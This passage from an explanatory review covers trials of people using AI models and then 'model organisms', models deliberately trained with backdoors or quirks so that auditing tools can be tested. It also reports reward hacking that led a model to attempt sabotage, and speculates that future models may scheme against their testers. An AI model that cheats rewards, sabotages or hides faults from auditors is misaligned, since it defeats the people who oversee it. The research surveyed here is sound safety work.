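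PreA saved time for specialists but not for patients, who first spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. The developers had also used simulated patients to choose between two versions of PreA. Only the chosen version went into the trial, so nobody knows whether real patients would have ranked them the same way.

In both hospital studies, the chatbot led the interview and a doctor received the result, so patients didn't have to decide which symptoms to mention or choose among several diagnoses. People in Bean and colleagues' study often went wrong at those two steps. Medical training may also help with them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial of 68 students in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one.

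### Cost, training and outdated models

Human trials are slow and expensive. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions and spent more than 22,000 hours in total, yet the main comparison was based on nine successes. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few completions had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for much higher completion rates.

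Participants may also be less skilled with language models than a determined user. Those in the laboratory trial had four hours of general training. More practice might have helped, although people who used the models more weren't detectably more successful on the one task with enough successes to check.

Models also change while trials are being run and published. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Two new models came out during the laboratory trial, and the AMIE researchers switched to a faster model after 50 patients because the original had become too slow.

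When a model improves, the work of the people who use it doesn't always improve as much. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or with none. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people needed by about 8 per cent. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but people using them produced work of about the same quality. An earlier paper with the same title (Merali, 2024) had found gains in both speed and quality among 300 translators. How much a better model improves the final work therefore seems to depend on the task.

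A nearly perfect score for a model alone isn't enough evidence that people will do well with it. Three such models were enough to show this, and results from newer models can't overturn it. But researchers need to repeat the trials to learn how often people now succeed and whether they still do better without a model. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms, as AMIE does, and still fail to persuade users to accept a correct suggestion. The laboratory completion rates are also a poor guide to what novices could do with current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating those rates as a worst case.

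A repeat of the medical study would also need a different kind of control group. Most people in the original control group searched the web, and search engines now often put an AI-generated answer above the results. Both biology teams had to block or avoid such answers to keep their control groups from using language models.

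## Models deliberately trained to misbehave

In most of the safety tests described so far, the situation was artificial, but a company had trained the model for ordinary use. In tests of a model organism, the model is artificial too, because researchers have given it a known fault. In the best-known early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoors persisted after the models went through safety training.

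The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a dangerous fault can remain in a model after safety training. Because they deliberately trained the fault into the model, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a fault, or that safety training would fail to remove one that arose another way.

### Three uses of a model organism

Researchers use model organisms to show that a fault is possible, to test whether a remedy removes it, and to test whether an auditor (a person or program that examines models for faults) can find it. An organism that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

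Researchers can use any model with a real backdoor, however it got there, to show that a backdoor can survive safety training. But they can use the model to show that ordinary training can produce a backdoor only if its own training resembles a developer's.

To test a remedy, researchers need a fault that responds to treatment as a natural one would. A planted fault may be so shallow that almost any further training removes it. The danger is clear from an experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took two versions of a model, Qwen3-32B, that other researchers had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence. This training had made the model less likely to misbehave in invented scenarios about murder and the unauthorised copying of data. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further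 on harmless, unrelated instructions. At its worst point, one version had lost 88 per cent of the improvement. The other, which had also trained on documents about the philosophy before it saw any example answers, had lost 39 per cent. (If misconduct had fallen from 50 to 10 per cent of runs, a rise back to 45 per cent would be a loss of about 88 per cent.)

The trained behaviour was desirable in this case, and they ran each test only once, but unrelated training could remove a planted fault in the same way. If a model trained to misbehave stops doing so after a new safety treatment, researchers should check whether the same amount of unrelated training would have had the same effect. A planted fault can also be unrealistically hard to remove, which would make a good treatment look ineffective.

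Researchers who test an auditor on a deliberately trained fault need that fault to leave the same clues as a natural one, both in what the model writes and in its internal activity. Extra clues make the auditor look better at finding natural faults than it is, and missing clues have the opposite effect.

### Animal models of depression

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for much longer. In 1984, Willner proposed three criteria for animal models of depression, and recent reviews such as *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* still use them. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) explains the criteria using learned helplessness, among other models. Seligman gave dogs electric shocks that they could not escape. When they later could escape, they passively accepted the shocks. According to one theory, people become depressed because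 they too believe they are helpless.

An animal model of depression has predictive validity if the drugs that help the animals are the same ones that help depressed people. Learned helplessness does well by this standard, because various antidepressants reverse it and the ineffective drugs that researchers tried did not. A model has face validity if the animals' symptoms resemble those of depressed people. Helpless animals share many of these symptoms, but learned helplessness is also associated with other psychiatric disorders.

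Willner used "construct validity" more narrowly than Cronbach and Meehl did, to mean that the animal's condition has the same underlying process and cause as the human one. Infant monkeys separated from their mothers behave much like young children in the same situation, presumably for the same reason, but researchers disagree about how the children's condition relates to depression in adults. Many animal models of depression fail at least one of the three criteria, according to *Animal Models of Depression*.

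Model organisms in AI usually have face validity, since researchers train them to show the symptom. Their construct validity is more doubtful, because a developer would not normally train a model on thousands of examples of a fault. Predictive validity is the hardest to check. Willner could compare animals with people because doctors already knew of drugs that worked, but AI safety researchers have few well-understood natural faults to use for comparison and no established treatments for them.

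*Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* points out that animal models need special criteria of validity because researchers have to argue by analogy from a sample to a different target population. AI researchers have an advantage because a model organism is often a released language model with a little extra training. It is like the released model in most respects, so doubts about the comparison concern the extra training.

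### Traces of the training method

Researchers usually make an organism by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on data that concerns little besides the fault. This leaves marks in the model's internal activity even when the model reads something unrelated, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated

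d = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

where h is the list of numbers that a middle layer of the model computes at that position.

They translated d into words with a tool called Patchscope. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the organism. They also added d to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With d added, a model that had learned false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it began a text on a "Cake Baking Method".

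Minder and colleagues then asked an AI auditor based on GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Using these results and asking each model five questions, the auditor identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of them (91 per cent). When it could ask 50 questions but had no information about internal activity, it succeeded for only 39 per cent.

They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset has the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along d with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third model's activity had changed so much that any such replacement disrupted it. Broad training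 of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

An auditor that relies on these traces may therefore be detecting narrow fine-tuning instead of a fault, a shortcut like those that restoration networks learn from simulated damage. A control group of models fine-tuned just as narrowly on something harmless could separate the two. Suppose an auditor flags 90 per cent of faulty models, 10 per cent of unaltered models and 85 per cent of the control group. Most of its success then comes from recognising the fine-tuning.

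Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, the AI auditor's average grade was no longer higher than the grade for naming the general subject. But the mixing also made the training less effective at instilling the false facts, especially in one of the three models.

### The same quirk from different recipes

If the training method leaves clues, organisms with the same fault should be easier or harder to detect depending on how researchers made them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained small models to have each quirk, using these kinds of data:

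| Data | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Conversations that show the quirk |
| Synthetic documents | Invented news articles, advertisements and other texts that contain the quirk indirectly |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to the same question, with training that favours the one showing the quirk |

The researchers used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material. For a seventh recipe, they put the quirk into the original preference training of OLMo 2, an open model whose full training data is public. This integrated recipe is closer to how a developer might instil a habit by accident.

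A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then tried four tools for reading the models' internal activity. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activity into the words the model would produce if the later layers did nothing.

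The tools' success still varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and the recipes that made detection hardest differed from one quirk to another. Quirks trained with the integrated recipe were usually among the hardest to detect. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8 per cent of attempts on integrated versions, compared with 41.1 per cent across all the recipes. Tests on conventional organisms may therefore overstate how well a tool would detect a habit that a model learned from its developer's own data.

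Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks, although it did for Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made detection much harder in two, much easier in two, and had little effect in the other four. Reshuffling the training data barely changed the results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences between recipes. But Szablewski and colleagues could check this only for the baking quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

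The researchers also trained fresh models to imitate the organisms' answers. These imitators showed the quirks about as often as the organisms did, but activation oracles identified the quirk in only 16.3 per cent of attempts. This may be because the imitators learned from answers in a model's ordinary style rather than from the odd texts used to train the organisms. Imitators are difficult test cases that take little effort to make. But difficulty alone doesn't make an organism realistic, and a tool that fails on imitators could still find faults that arise naturally.

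Small details in the training data can also change how far a planted behaviour spreads. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put the answers to mathematics problems in a box, it boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also stated the rule about boxes, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent. When the added sentence said only that the question belonged to a larger set of problems, the figure was 62.5 per cent, and they cannot explain why it rose. So if a model trained to misbehave does so in many situations, that is weak evidence that a natural fault would spread as widely.

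### Comparing an organism with its base model

Researchers could catch some of these problems by checking each organism against its base model, the model they started from. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria:

| Criterion | What they measure |
|---|---|
| The organism has the intended fault | How often it shows the fault with the trigger present and with the trigger absent |
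| It keeps its general abilities | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the quality of its conversation, as graded by another model |
| Its output looks natural | Whether its written reasoning differs recognisably from the base model's, and whether its activations reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning |

To measure the naturalness of the reasoning, they have the organism and its base model solve the same school mathematics problems. Another language model sees a few labelled examples and then tries to tell which of the two wrote each new piece of reasoning. If its accuracy is a, the score is

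naturalness = 2 × (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a score of 1, while perfect recognition gives a score of 0.

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 80 model organisms from Pando, a published collection. Each had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, such as buying only cars from 2010 or earlier. Pando's developers had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Wang and colleagues trained new versions of all 80 from the same base model, with the same rules, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives average scores as percentages of the base model's.

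| Measure | Released organisms | Retrained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Chat quality | 85.7 | 94.1 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7 | 88.0 |

The 46.7 per cent figure means that the other model recognised the author about 77 per cent of the time, since 2 × (1 − 0.767) is about 0.47. It does not mean that more than half of the reasoning was unnatural. The loss of chat quality is not unique to Pando. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment in June 2026, had already reported that many released organisms had become worse at following instructions.

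Narrow fine-tuning does not always leave readable traces in a model's activations. Only about 1 per cent of the words decoded from the car organisms' activations concerned the fine-tuning, even in the released versions. The share was nearly a quarter for Szablewski and colleagues' organisms trained on synthetic documents containing false baking facts.

### How damage affects detection

Wang and colleagues then tried nine methods of discovering the car rules. In most, an AI agent saw ten of an organism's decisions and a tool's output, then wrote down the rule it inferred. Another model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. The researchers ran the methods on the released and retrained versions and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the organisms' scores.

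The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in the four scores explained 25 per cent of the variation in its improvement, on top of what the depth of the rule explained. This link remained significant whichever organism the researchers left out. Only one other method showed a link that was still significant after correction for multiple tests, and leaving out a single organism could make that link disappear.

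Comparing organisms with different rules would have been misleading, because some rules were simpler than they looked. A rule with several questions might give the same answer as the single question of whether the car was used. Simple rules are easier to guess, and they also do less damage to a model that learns them. Among the released organisms, those with better knowledge and chat quality therefore had rules that were easier to discover by nearly every method. This included a method that gave the agent only the ten decisions, with no tool and no further contact with the organism, so chat quality could not have affected its success. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for how simple the rules were, none of the correlations remained significant. Comparing two organisms with the same rule avoids most of the problem, although a complex rule could still affect how much both scores change.

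Artefacts of training can therefore distort an audit in either direction, since traces of narrow data make a fault easier to find and general damage can make it harder. For example, a released car organism gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, because it had learned to answer only yes or no. An auditor who relied on explanations would fail with this organism but might succeed with a faulty model that could still hold a conversation. Damage also seems to matter for 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, where success with the logit lens correlated at 0.76 with the organisms' knowledge and at 0.61 with their chat quality.

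The results were less consistent for a new set of medical organisms. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. For the 163 organisms that learned their bias well enough, they tested whether the validation scores predicted how well an AI auditor would do, with and without tools for reading the models' internal activity. Only one of the 60 correlations remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

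The tools' raw output was more closely related to the scores, but not always in the same direction. One tool revealed more about the bias against Asian patients when an organism had higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less about the bias against women when an organism had better chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues conclude that the validation scores predict how visible a planted bias will be, but nobody could tell from these results whether a higher score would make a new fault easier or harder to see.

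An auditor without internal tools did much better when the organisms mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). They mentioned it in 79 per cent of biased answers for race, 44 per cent for gender and 9 per cent for age. The correlation partly reflects differences between the three biases, since the auditor also found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

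### Moving an organism back towards its base model

To reduce the damage, Wang and colleagues merge an organism with its base model by averaging their weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes:

W_merged = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_organism

The result is the base model when q is 0 and the original organism when q is 1. For example, a weight that is 0.40 in the base model and 0.50 in the organism becomes 0.48 when q is 0.8.

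The method works only if the fault remains when q is lowered enough to repair much of the damage. In one model trained to have the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, but at 0.6 or below it was too rare to meet the researchers' threshold. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the base model's, and the naturalness of its reasoning rose from 91 to 100 per cent.

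The average benefit was much smaller. On a combined score with a maximum of 1, merging raised the average for successful DPO organisms from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, and by 0.005 or less for the other two. DPO organisms were already close to the base model, so there was little damage to repair.

These criteria also favour merging, because they reward closeness to the base model and merging moves a model towards its base. A model with a natural fault may be further from its base, since the training that produced the fault may also have changed the model's style of reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe their criteria as proxies for realism and warn that researchers could optimise for them too heavily.

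Fixing one artefact can also create another. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated data into the training data to remove the traces that training leaves in a model's activations. When Wang and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations, the model organisms' reasoning became easier to recognise in all six comparisons. With one set of conversations, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the base model.

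### Faults that emerge from reward hacking

Researchers can recreate the conditions in which a fault might develop instead of planting it directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program rewards it for success. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making code report that it passed its tests when it did not. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, and then began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

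This model organism arguably has better construct validity, in Willner's sense, than one trained on examples of sabotage, because developers do use reinforcement learning and models do find ways to cheat. But the experiment was partly artificial. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about ways to cheat, through documents or instructions, and chose tasks they knew allowed cheating. The result shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often either would occur if a developer gave the model no such help and tried to fix tasks that allowed cheating.

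The effect also doesn't depend entirely on one company's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report some of the same effect in a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They have published their models and data, so auditors elsewhere can practise on a fault that emerged during training.

A fully natural fault is harder to study. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it suspects that changes in training were responsible. The origin of these faults is as realistic as possible, but the company learned how serious they were only after the audits. It has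 since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Why researchers still plant faults

The main reason for deliberately training models to misbehave is still that researchers can't check their findings about a natural model against a known answer. Szablewski and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which teams examined a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers. The teams identified the objective, and the organisers could confirm this because they had planted it.

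Some researchers also defend organisms by arguing that today's natural faults may be a poor guide to future ones. *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* argues that artificial problems will tend to be more useful, because future systems will be more aware of their situation and may scheme against their testers. For example, testers can write the beginning of a model's answer and let the model continue, which may reveal something it would otherwise conceal. This may work now only because current models don't watch for this technique. Researchers could train an organism to resist it, but they would have no natural example of the future fault to compare with the organism.

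Until such examples exist, testing on varied organisms offers some protection. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms that show the fault at similar rates but were made with several recipes, kinds of data and base models. A tool that finds the fault regardless of the recipe is less likely to depend on traces left by one recipe. It could still depend on something all the recipes share, since in each of them researchers chose the fault first and then built training data around it.
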